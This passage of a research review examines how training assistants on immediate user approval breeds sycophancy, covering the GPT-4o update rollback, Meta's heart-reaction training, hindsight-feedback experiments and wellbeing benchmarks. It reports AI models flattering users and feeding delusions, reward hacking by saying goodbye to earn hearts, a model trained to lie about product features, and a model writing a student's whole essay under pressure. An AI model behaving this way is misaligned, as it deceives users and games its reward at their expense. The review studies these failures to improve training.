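For example, if p were 40 percent and N were 4, the chances would be 40 percent, about 3 percent and about 87 percent. The researchers ran the last two kinds as comparisons. Their standard preference model behaved most like the first of the three. As N rose, the share of distorting responses neither increased nor fell substantially.

This result is better than the raw ratings would suggest, because the share of such conversations should have risen if the preference model had scored them higher, as users apparently did. But the model also did little to remove them, even though its training covered honesty and harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues conclude that standard preference models may not be enough to reduce distortion reliably.

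An average can stay unchanged because opposite preferences cancel out, and in the published examples the model sometimes gave a higher score to the response labelled as distorting. In one, a tired user who has not eaten and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The response labelled as distorting, which scored 0.838, orders the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other, which scored −0.139, gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. If those scores follow the usual formula, the predicted share of raters who would prefer the orders is about 73 percent.

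The label is questionable here. A hungry person with a deadline may be grateful for a simple instruction, both that evening and a month later. In another example, both responses advise a parent to keep the television off during a toddler's tantrum, differing mainly in how firmly they say it. The researchers also found cases where Opus classified responses differently for no apparent reason. Some of the responses that the preference model failed to discourage may therefore have been help that users would endorse. The prompts were also artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the test is weak evidence of how often training rewards distortion in ordinary use.

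### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company trains a model on momentary approval and then relies on more of that approval to evaluate it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it described several causes.

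OpenAI combined the extra reward based on thumbs ratings with better use of memory, more recent data and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

A made-up example shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.6 on a reward for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share w of the total weight, the candid reply leads by:

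0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w = 0.2 − 0.5w

Moving 15 percent of the weight to approval leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.125. After three such changes, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.025, so training reinforces flattery.

The checks before release did not stop the update. Prepared tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and they were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

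The numbers were favourable, but a few experienced people were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Four employees said the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found that HH seemed off, too eager to keep conversations going and extravagant in its praise of users. OpenAI's own accounts do not mention that HH raised daily returns.

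If the reporting is right, users were more satisfied in the moment with the version that OpenAI soon withdrew, and were also more likely to return to it. The return rate did not act as a check on the ratings, at least over the length of a test. This casts doubt on the company's view that people come back because ChatGPT is useful.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many users complained immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the flattery was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

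OpenAI's accounts do not establish why the public disliked a model that test users had liked. The people who complained may have been unusually attentive, while the average user remained content. Users may also judge praise differently when a stranger receives it. A person may enjoy reading "your idea is brilliant" about their own idea, but find the same praise absurd in a screenshot about a cereal cafe. Public attention also gave users a reason to doubt compliments they might otherwise have accepted. Public complaints and staff monitoring over a weekend led to the correction. Nobody had later asked the test users whether they still preferred HH.

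The withdrawal also removed only part of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Without the comparison with HH, users might never have complained loudly enough for the company to act.

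The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In one case, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet and advised him to contact national security agencies. Such cases cannot show how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. They resemble the cases of false belief in the Claude data, in which users felt helped while being misled. Some of the people the Times reported on returned daily for many hours, which would have counted in the product's favour on any measure of use.

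OpenAI said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to staff impressions, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and announce even small updates. Most of these reforms rely on trained observers noticing a problem. Only one came close to asking users for a considered judgment. In its first account, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", a promise it repeated in other words that August.

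### The protests over replacing GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems. Many users still wanted the old model back. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers.

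In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, such as seeing it as a friend or companion. About 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent did both. Another theme was the loss of choice between models. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

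The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, and people who use a protest hashtag are not typical users. They were also writing for an audience and may have exaggerated their grief. More than half the posts matched none of Lai's categories. In the abstract, Lai calls the forced removal of choice "a key catalyst" of collective protest, but the analysis shows only that language about coercion and language about rights tended to appear together.

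One interpretation attributes the protest to flattery and attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reads the movement as grief over a lost companion, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem. Two of the multi-week experiments give this view some support. Kirk's participants grew more attached to warm chatbots without finding them more helpful, and Ibrahim's continued to approve of a flattering one. On this interpretation, the protesters' loyalty was momentary satisfaction repeated many times, and OpenAI would have served them best by keeping to its decision to retire the model.

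The other interpretation is that the protesters' stated reasons were their real ones. Many had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it directly with its replacement, so they knew much more than a rater does on first reading a response. Some gave reasons unrelated to warmth. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who valued GPT-4o for critiques of fiction because it noticed irony and subtext without being asked. That user said GPT-5 had pretended to read a story it clearly hadn't. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, includes a complaint that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself, alongside comments from people who felt they had lost a friend. Users who had built their work around one model also had a practical reason to object to losing it without notice.

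Attachment alone does not show that a preference is unconsidered. An isolated person might understand what GPT-4o is, know that it flatters, and still decide, by their own values, that a friendly conversation each evening improves their life. Neither the posts nor OpenAI's usage figures can show whether that person would still think so if they could see how the conversations affected their other relationships.

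OpenAI's handling of the change gave people another reason to be angry. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that during the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. An employee later posted disparaging remarks about the model or its supporters. A user could resent these actions, and the loss of a paid feature, without being especially attached to GPT-4o, so the protest mixed opinions about the model with opinions about the company.

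OpenAI's explanation for restoring GPT-4o includes elements of both interpretations. In its January retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. With those options available, OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February, about two weeks after the notice. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, when OpenAI planned to remove it from all plans.

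The company added that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. This low figure is better evidence that OpenAI could retire the model without losing much business than that most protesters came to endorse the decision once they got used to the newer models. It is a share of all users, most of whom could not choose GPT-4o because they did not pay. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of users had access, 0.1 percent of the total would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. Some people may also have preferred GPT-4o without bothering to select it each time, or may have left ChatGPT altogether.

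A fairer test would have given willing users each model for several weeks without telling them which was which, then compared their work with each and asked which they wanted to keep. Outsiders can no longer run this test with the version of GPT-4o that people were defending. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that OpenAI removed the continually updated version from its service for developers on 17 February 2026, and that the latest fixed version still available there dates from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025.

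The style settings partly accommodate both interpretations. A user who sets ChatGPT to be friendlier makes that choice outside any particular argument or crisis, so it is probably more considered than a thumbs-up in the middle of one. The setting can change the tone without changing the facts, as OpenAI's Model Spec requires. But some users may have valued GPT-4o because it agreed with them, and a warmer tone alone will not satisfy them.

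## Experiments in training on later or better-informed feedback

Instead of training assistants on users' first reactions, researchers have tried showing raters the consequences of a response before they rate it, rewarding qualities that should help users in the long run, and rewarding the assistant based on how a conversation ends. Most of these experiments use small models and simulated users, whereas training on live user approval has been tested at a much larger scale.

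### Training on live approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI to earn heart reactions, which users give by pressing and holding a response. Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart. Meta added users' reactions to its other rewards, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update it withdrew, but Meta's team also published the weight given to each reward.

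The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely linked to retention. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in their second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer.

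Han's team then trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of which had received a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta saw in live tests, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. A company can use such a model to predict which version users will love before releasing it, but not to find out which is more accurate.

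The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The rewards for safety and for expert annotators' judgments of helpfulness were the same in all three, and only the weight on hearts differed. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | Baseline | +9.7 percent | +28 percent |
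| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4 percent | 12.8 percent | 12.7 percent |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.8 percent |

The 28 percent increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, but the zero point of such a score is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. If the scores follow the usual formula for preference models, annotators would choose the baseline's response over the most heart-trained one about 56 percent of the time. This loss is modest, and the version with the lower weight lost much less.

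The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The version trained most heavily on hearts began saying goodbye to people who had not finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered each time with another goodbye. Both heart-trained versions also ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions. Training for approval had made the chatbot less likely to prolong a conversation, so momentary satisfaction and engagement moved in opposite directions.

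An older experiment rewarded engagement instead. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on how people used social chatbots made by the company Chai, then used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 percent. A company could therefore already raise engagement by selecting for it, though the underlying model is long obsolete and the product was not a general-purpose assistant.

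Meta's largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The test did not ask users for a later judgment. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for responses that already score highly on helpfulness, which might stop the needless goodbyes. They also name retention and trust as future signals, but warn that very long-term ones such as retention can be much harder to model.

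### Showing raters the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. A customer who has just chosen a television is satisfied because she expects it to suit her. The assistant can raise her expectations, and so its rating, either by finding her a better television or by exaggerating what the television can do.

The researchers define what matters to the user as the total value of what happens after the conversation, with later events counting for less:

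Utility = sum over future steps t of γ^t × value of step t

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An immediate rating is an estimate of this sum based on what the user believes, so the assistant can raise the rating by changing those beliefs. Hindsight feedback bases the estimate on what is true, so the assistant can raise it only by changing what the user does.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, puts this into practice with language models playing most of the parts:

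1. A simulated customer with a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks with the assistants of two shops.
2. The customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
3. A simulator shows the customer what followed, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The customer chooses the shop that gave better service.
5. The researchers train the assistant on these choices, either through a preference model or directly.

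Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step. Liang's team tried both approaches in shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The assistant could see each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified, while the customer had to ask about them. For each setting the team collected 11,000 comparisons, using Llama-3.1-70B as customer, simulator and rater, and trained two much smaller models as assistants.

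A customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought something that failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. One small model trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71 because most of them had bought something that failed the requirement. When the model was trained on hindsight feedback instead, its average rating was 0.41 and its customers' average utility was 0.18.

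The researchers then recruited 200 people and gave each a shopping task with one of two assistants. Participants chose what to ask, read replies the models had written in advance, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
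| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64 percent | 23 percent |

Before the outcome, participants rated the assistant trained on immediate feedback only 0.05 points higher than the one trained on better-informed feedback. Afterwards they rated it more than a point lower, so the first ratings had overstated its advantage by 1.11 points. This supports the optimistic view, because the better-informed training barely reduced immediate satisfaction. In Kirk's four-week trial of warm and cool chatbots, by contrast, the ranking did not reverse, though the early favourite's lead shrank.

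The setting favoured hindsight feedback, though. The researchers assigned the requirement, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. A single fact settled whether the purchase was good, and the outcome came within minutes. Immediate feedback had taught the model to lie about product features, which is easier to detect in hindsight than flattery is. The benefit may have extended beyond shopping. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model scored 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 with immediate feedback. The improvement on a test of sycophancy was much smaller, from 0.685 to 0.667, where lower is better.

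Liang's team also proves that a rater who sees far enough ahead will judge almost as if they saw everything. How far they need to see depends on γ, because a rater who sees N steps ahead misses at most a γ^(N+1) share of the possible consequences. For 20 steps, that limit is 11 percent if γ is 0.9 but 81 percent if γ is 0.99. A person choosing a career cares about events decades away, so even a long simulation could leave out most of what matters to them.

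### When the simulated consequences are wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors give the assistant no reason to mislead users, because the errors do not depend on what the assistant said. The argument is convincing for random errors. Suppose that honest replies lead to a good purchase 90 percent of the time and misleading ones 40 percent. If the simulator reports the wrong outcome a fifth of the time at random, the reported rates are 74 and 44 percent. The honest reply's lead shrinks from 50 points to 30, but training still favours it.

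Errors that are all in the same direction are more dangerous. Suppose blunt messages to a former partner actually go well 30 percent of the time and gentle ones 50 percent, but the simulator expects blunt ones to go well 60 percent of the time. Training will then favour advice to be blunt. The assistant learns the simulator's mistake without deceiving anyone, and raters who see only simulated outcomes cannot correct it.

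A simulator that shares the assistant's biases makes this more likely. A model inclined to tell a user that her message is honest and brave may also predict that it will move her former partner. Liang's team tested part of this problem by using the small assistant's own underlying model as the simulator. Average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback, so a weak simulator was good enough for this task. But a shared bias can distort a prediction of how a former partner will react far more easily than a judgment about whether a television has a listed feature.

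Personal advice also makes it harder to keep the simulator's errors independent of the assistant's replies. In the shop, the facts about each product exist separately from the conversation, so the simulator can ignore the assistant's claims. But nearly all the information available about a former partner comes from the user's account. If the simulator is given the whole conversation, the assistant's description of the partner as selfish can bias its prediction, while the user's first message alone provides very little information.

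The simulated rater is another possible source of error. Liang's team checked it on ten scenarios, and its choices matched the majority of 30 people every time. But with so few scenarios, a rater that agreed with the majority only 74 percent of the time would still match all ten about one time in twenty.

Even accurate hindsight can miss a fault if it leaves out relevant information. In one of Liang's examples, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. She would have been content afterwards, because she learned that her dishwasher had adjustable racks but not that she could have saved $180. The researchers call this partial hindsight, and they also tried a version that revealed everything. Real users nearly always have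 only partial hindsight. For example, someone who stays in a job on an assistant's advice finds out how staying went but can only guess how leaving would have gone.

### Training an assistant to challenge people well

Another approach is to ask raters to forecast long-term benefit and train toward qualities that might produce it. Kumar's team, whose earlier study had judges rank Reddit advice by effectiveness and by long-term benefit, has tried this on personal advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) first asked whether assistants adapt their approach to the situation, as a good adviser would.

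The researchers sorted replies by how comforting they were and by whether they helped the person see the situation realistically and make their own choice. A reply could constructively support or challenge someone, or give neutral practical help. It failed if it comforted them without helping them think, which the researchers call enabling, or if it was harsh and offered no way forward.

On 1,280 Reddit posts, a model used as a judge put 46.2 percent of top-rated human comments in the constructive, reassuring group, compared with 91.3 percent of replies from Gemini 3 Pro, 95.5 percent from Claude Opus 4.5 and 99.8 percent from GPT-5.1, three leading models of late 2025. Two other judges put fewer replies in that group, about 14 percent of the human comments and 55 to 92 percent of the models' replies. The figures depend heavily on the judge, but under all three judges the models' replies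 were much more uniform than the human comments.

Uniform reassurance may be no worse than the human comments, about 41 percent of which the first judge classed as enabling or needlessly harsh. Reddit users may vote for a comment because it is funny or cruel, so the most popular reply to a person in trouble may not give the wisest advice.

The team also looked at where the habit comes from, using versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, saved at several stages of training. The reassuring share was 26.9 percent after basic training, rose to 70.2 percent after the model learned from example responses, reached 78.2 percent after training on preferences and ended at 74 percent. In this model, most of the increase came before any training on preferences. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it suggests that if the example responses already teach the habit, better-informed ratings alone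 might leave much of it in place.

Kumar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training three versions of Olmo to imitate the human replies, but it failed. The models' replies became as varied as people's, but in situations where the human had challenged someone constructively, 57 to 68 percent of the imitations were harsh without being constructive. The researchers asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank replies twice, once by what the advice seeker would want now and once by what would help them make progress, even if it was less comforting. On both questions, each imitation model beat the original in only about a quarter of rankings.

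The best of 13 training recipes handled the choice of approach separately from the wording. In the first stage, Olmo wrote several replies to each post, some with guidance drawn from the human comment, and the researchers trained it on the reply whose approach was closest to the human's. This taught Olmo when to challenge someone without making it copy how Reddit users do it. In the second stage, Olmo wrote eight new replies to each post, and another model scored them for tone, understanding of the situation, truthfulness, potential harm and padding. Reinforcement learning favoured the higher-scoring replies.

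A new group of 159 experienced raters compared the retrained model with the original Olmo. They ranked the retrained model higher 56.3 percent of the time for longer-term help (plus or minus about 4 points) and 49.5 percent of the time for immediate preference. A company could apparently make a small expected gain in longer-term help while losing little immediate appeal. But the raters also scored the new replies 0.21 points higher for potential harm on a 7-point scale. The model judges had predicted less harm, so a company that relied on them alone would have believed it had improved safety as well as helpfulness.

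As in the team's earlier study, the raters were predicting what would help strangers, and nobody observed what happened to the people who wrote the posts. An onlooker may think a challenging reply will help someone in the long run, but the reply may make that person stop listening. The raters' warning about harm is also a prediction. The experiment shows that training can produce advice that experienced people expect to be better later, but not that the advice proves better or that its recipients come to endorse it.

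Other tests by Kumar's team suggest that the model's failure to challenge people comes more from habit than from missing information. A simple classifier could identify 75 percent of the posts that called for a challenge from the original Olmo's internal activity before it wrote a reply, but Olmo's replies challenged the person in only 5 percent of those cases. Much of the classifier's signal came from the wording of the posts, so this does not mean that Olmo had computed the right response. Steering the model away from sycophancy raised its rate of warranted challenges only from 16 to 20 percent, which suggests that removing flattery is not enough to produce good criticism.

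### A month of reasonable replies

All the methods so far judge a single reply or a short conversation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's unclear romantic signals. The assistant replies that the person is probably just busy and that she shouldn't overthink it. Suppose she asks 20 times in a month. Each answer is sensible and kind on its own, but at the end of the month she learns that the person was never interested and wishes she had faced it sooner.

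Each of the 20 replies would have earned a good rating, and a careful reviewer might find nothing wrong with any of them. The company must decide which replies to discourage based on one bad outcome, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. *UserRL* (2025), a system for training assistants over several turns, includes two simple ways to divide a reward. One treats every turn equally, which would penalize the first reply as much as the twentieth. The other credits each turn with the rewards that follow it, giving less weight to more distant ones. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, the first reply would get about 14 percent of the last one's penalty. Neither rule identifies the repetition as the fault.

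A large number of users can help. In some months, the assistant might tell a user on her fifth request that she has asked this before and seems to need a real answer. If those months tend to end better, training will gradually make the remark more common. But the signal is weak, because most of what happens in a romance has nothing to do with the assistant. If the remark raised the share of good endings from 50 to 55 percent, a company would need about 1,600 users who got the remark and 1,600 who didn't to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The assistant would also need a record of earlier conversations to recognize a repeated request.

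Anderson and colleagues discuss three remedies, which differ greatly in cost. The cheapest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or consider the other person's view. A judge could mark down "they're probably just busy" on the first evening, because nobody can know that yet. The company gets a score immediately, without contacting the user. However, researchers first have to show that the behaviour leads to better outcomes, and a model may learn to perform it mechanically, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye. An assistant that asks "How might he see it?" every evening would score well but might not help the user.

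A more expensive remedy is to train a model that predicts the final outcome from the conversation so far. The company gathers real outcomes for some users, then gives each reply credit for the change in the forecast:

Credit for a reply = γ × forecast after the reply − forecast before it

Suppose γ is 1, and the forecast chance of a good ending is 60 percent at first, 57 percent after five rounds of reassurance and 30 percent after twenty. The later replies are assigned most of the blame, which seems right. Over the whole month, the changes add up to the last forecast minus the first. The company can therefore add this credit to the reward for the real outcome without changing which overall behaviour gets the most reward, provided it handles the final step suitably. The forecasts help the assistant learn sooner, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good ending.

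Comparing whole histories requires the most data. The company compares one month of use from each of two users and trains the assistant to favor the kind of behavior that ended in less regret, so nobody has to decide which reply was at fault. To collect as many comparisons as Liang's team did for each task, the company would need outcomes from 22,000 user-months. If one user in ten answered a follow-up question, it would have to ask 220,000 users, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of them.

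A greater difficulty is that a real user can't live the same month twice. Liang's simulated customer could visit both shops, but with real users the company has to compare different people, one of whom may have had a kinder partner or an easier problem. An A/B test would balance such differences over a large group, though each single comparison would remain noisy. The company must also wait a month for every round of data, and by then it may have replaced the model.

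Critics object that follow-ups will be sparse, biased and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and propose an optional mode that helps users with their long-term goals and collects as little data as possible. They point out that the alternative is to keep training toward engagement and approval, targets that also affect people's lives and that nobody audits. An optional mode addresses the objection about intrusiveness better than the one about bias. People who choose a mode that challenges them are likely to differ from those who don't, and an assistant trained on their outcomes may suit the others badly.

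### Rewards from longer conversations

Much recent work trains assistants on conversations of several turns, but the later feedback usually comes from within the same task. One setting in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a reward only when the conversation reaches an outcome, such as solving a customer's problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a model to imitate users, then lets an assistant practise with it and rewards success at the task. The simulated user also produces thoughts and reactions, which *MIMESIS* turns into coaching notes on individual replies. These notes address the credit-assignment problem of working out which replies contributed to the outcome, but they are only as reliable as the simulation.

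Real users supply similar information in their replies. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) observes that a reward at the end of a conversation shows whether it succeeded, but not where it changed course. The user's next message can help locate the turning point, because it may approve a step, reject it or correct a misunderstanding. The gains appeared only when users' reactions contained such information. A programmer who writes that the code crashed gives the assistant a little hindsight, while the woman who thanks it for saying he is probably busy gives it none.

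*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports improvements from training on real conversations and the corrections users wrote in them. The experiments used a fixed dataset. The next step would be to let a deployed assistant keep learning from its users, which should bring much larger gains, according to the paper. It would also bring larger risks if those users reward flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed.

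Training with simulated users can have side effects too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes practice tasks in which the simulated user held back information and the model had to ask for it. After this training, the model asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. The model's developers added two penalties to the reward for helpfulness, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer, and the unnecessary questions became less frequent. Meta's heart-trained chatbot, by contrast, asked too few questions.

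Measures taken over weeks or months could eventually serve as rewards too. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) urges researchers to build long-term evaluations that developers can optimize against. Any such measure would be a proxy, and a model trained hard to raise it might learn a trick, like saying goodbye, that raises the score without serving users better. Kumar's team found a mild form of this problem when it repeatedly picked the best of 64 replies according to one judge. By a second judge's scores, the gain in quality was only 56 percent as large. A company would therefore need to keep some long-term measures out of training and use them only to check the result.

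Companies rarely publish the full list of rewards they train on, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them trains a general-purpose assistant on what users report weeks later. OpenAI's promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction is too vague to show whether it does. Meta tested the versions it trained on heart reactions with users of a commercial assistant, but a heart is an immediate signal.

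## Measures of long-term wellbeing and the disputes over them

A company that wants to judge its assistant by what happens weeks later could ask users whether they regret taking some advice, how much progress they have made toward a goal, or how satisfied they are with their lives. The same assistant can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another, and researchers disagree about which questions a company should ask and whether it should train on the answers.

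### What the proposals would record

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one optional mode that it optimizes and tests for long-term wellbeing. The user would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. If the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. Days or weeks later, the provider would ask consenting users about regret, clarity and progress toward their goals. Providers would still use ordinary preference training for coding, summaries and similar work.

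For studies of general wellbeing, Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", which people rate from 1 to 7. The PERMA Profiler has 23 questions, mainly about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. "Engagement" means absorption in an activity rather than use of a product, so a user who spent an evening painting instead of chatting with an AI might score higher on it.

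Psychologists have tested these scales thoroughly, but an assistant is unlikely to change users' scores much. Suppose good advice raises life satisfaction by half a standard deviation for one user in 50 and does nothing for the rest. The average rises by 0.01 standard deviations, and a company comparing two versions of its assistant would need about 157,000 answers per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. People also get used to improvements, so some of the effect may fade before the company surveys them. A question about a specific decision is more sensitive. Someone who asked the assistant whether to move to another city can say whether she is glad she moved, even if her overall life satisfaction has not changed.

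Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) propose a broader set of outcomes in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They argue that training on immediate reactions overlooks how repeated use affects four parts of a person's wellbeing. They describe the benefits and risks but do not specify a test for each, so the last column gives examples of what a company might measure.

| Part of wellbeing | Benefit at the time | Possible later cost | Example of a measure |
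|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Less effort, faster work | Weaker memory, judgment and skills | Performance on a task without the assistant |
| Relationships | Advice, practice, company | Less patience with other people | Satisfaction with time spent with others |
| Emotion | Relief and comfort | Dependence, less tolerance of conflict | Distress when the assistant is unavailable |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, freedom to explore | Less trust in one's own judgment | Ordinary decisions made without asking |

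Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A company that measured only the specialists' output would have missed the loss. Other harms may not show up in any individual's results. If thousands of writers use the same assistant for ideas, each may be pleased with the result even though their work becomes more alike.

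In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should support human flourishing as well as prevent harm, and should let users and communities define flourishing. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for long studies that track autonomy, skill and resilience as well as mood and loneliness. Because such studies are slow, the team also suggests early signs that might predict later benefit, such as whether users feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others.

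A company needs to check those feelings before relying on them. Flattery made people feel more understood in the experiments by Ibrahim's team, and it could make them feel more competent too. Laukkonen also suggests a measure that is harder to fake, which counts help as a success if the user completes a task and gains the skill to do it alone next time. A company could test this by asking someone who practises Spanish with the assistant to translate a new text without it.

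Stray and colleagues point out that public agencies assess wellbeing by combining feelings that people report ("I am tired"), facts that people report ("I went to work today") and statistics such as the unemployment rate. A company could do the same on a small scale by asking a user who is looking for work both whether the search is going well and how many applications she has sent.

### Benchmarks that score behaviour

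Follow-up studies take weeks, so several groups test how an assistant behaves and infer whether that behaviour is likely to help people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests and comes from a team led by the MIT Media Lab. It turns 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour that an assistant should show or avoid, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning or making value judgments on their behalf.

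For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, with instructions to draw out a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7 percent | 53.1 percent |
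| Privacy and security | 80.6 percent | 72.8 percent |
| Social relationships | 67.0 percent | 53.9 percent |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0 percent | 43.9 percent |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9 percent | 16.3 percent |

The models did worst on learning, where a user's immediate wish for a finished answer most often conflicts with a later wish to have learned something. In one conversation, a simulated student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

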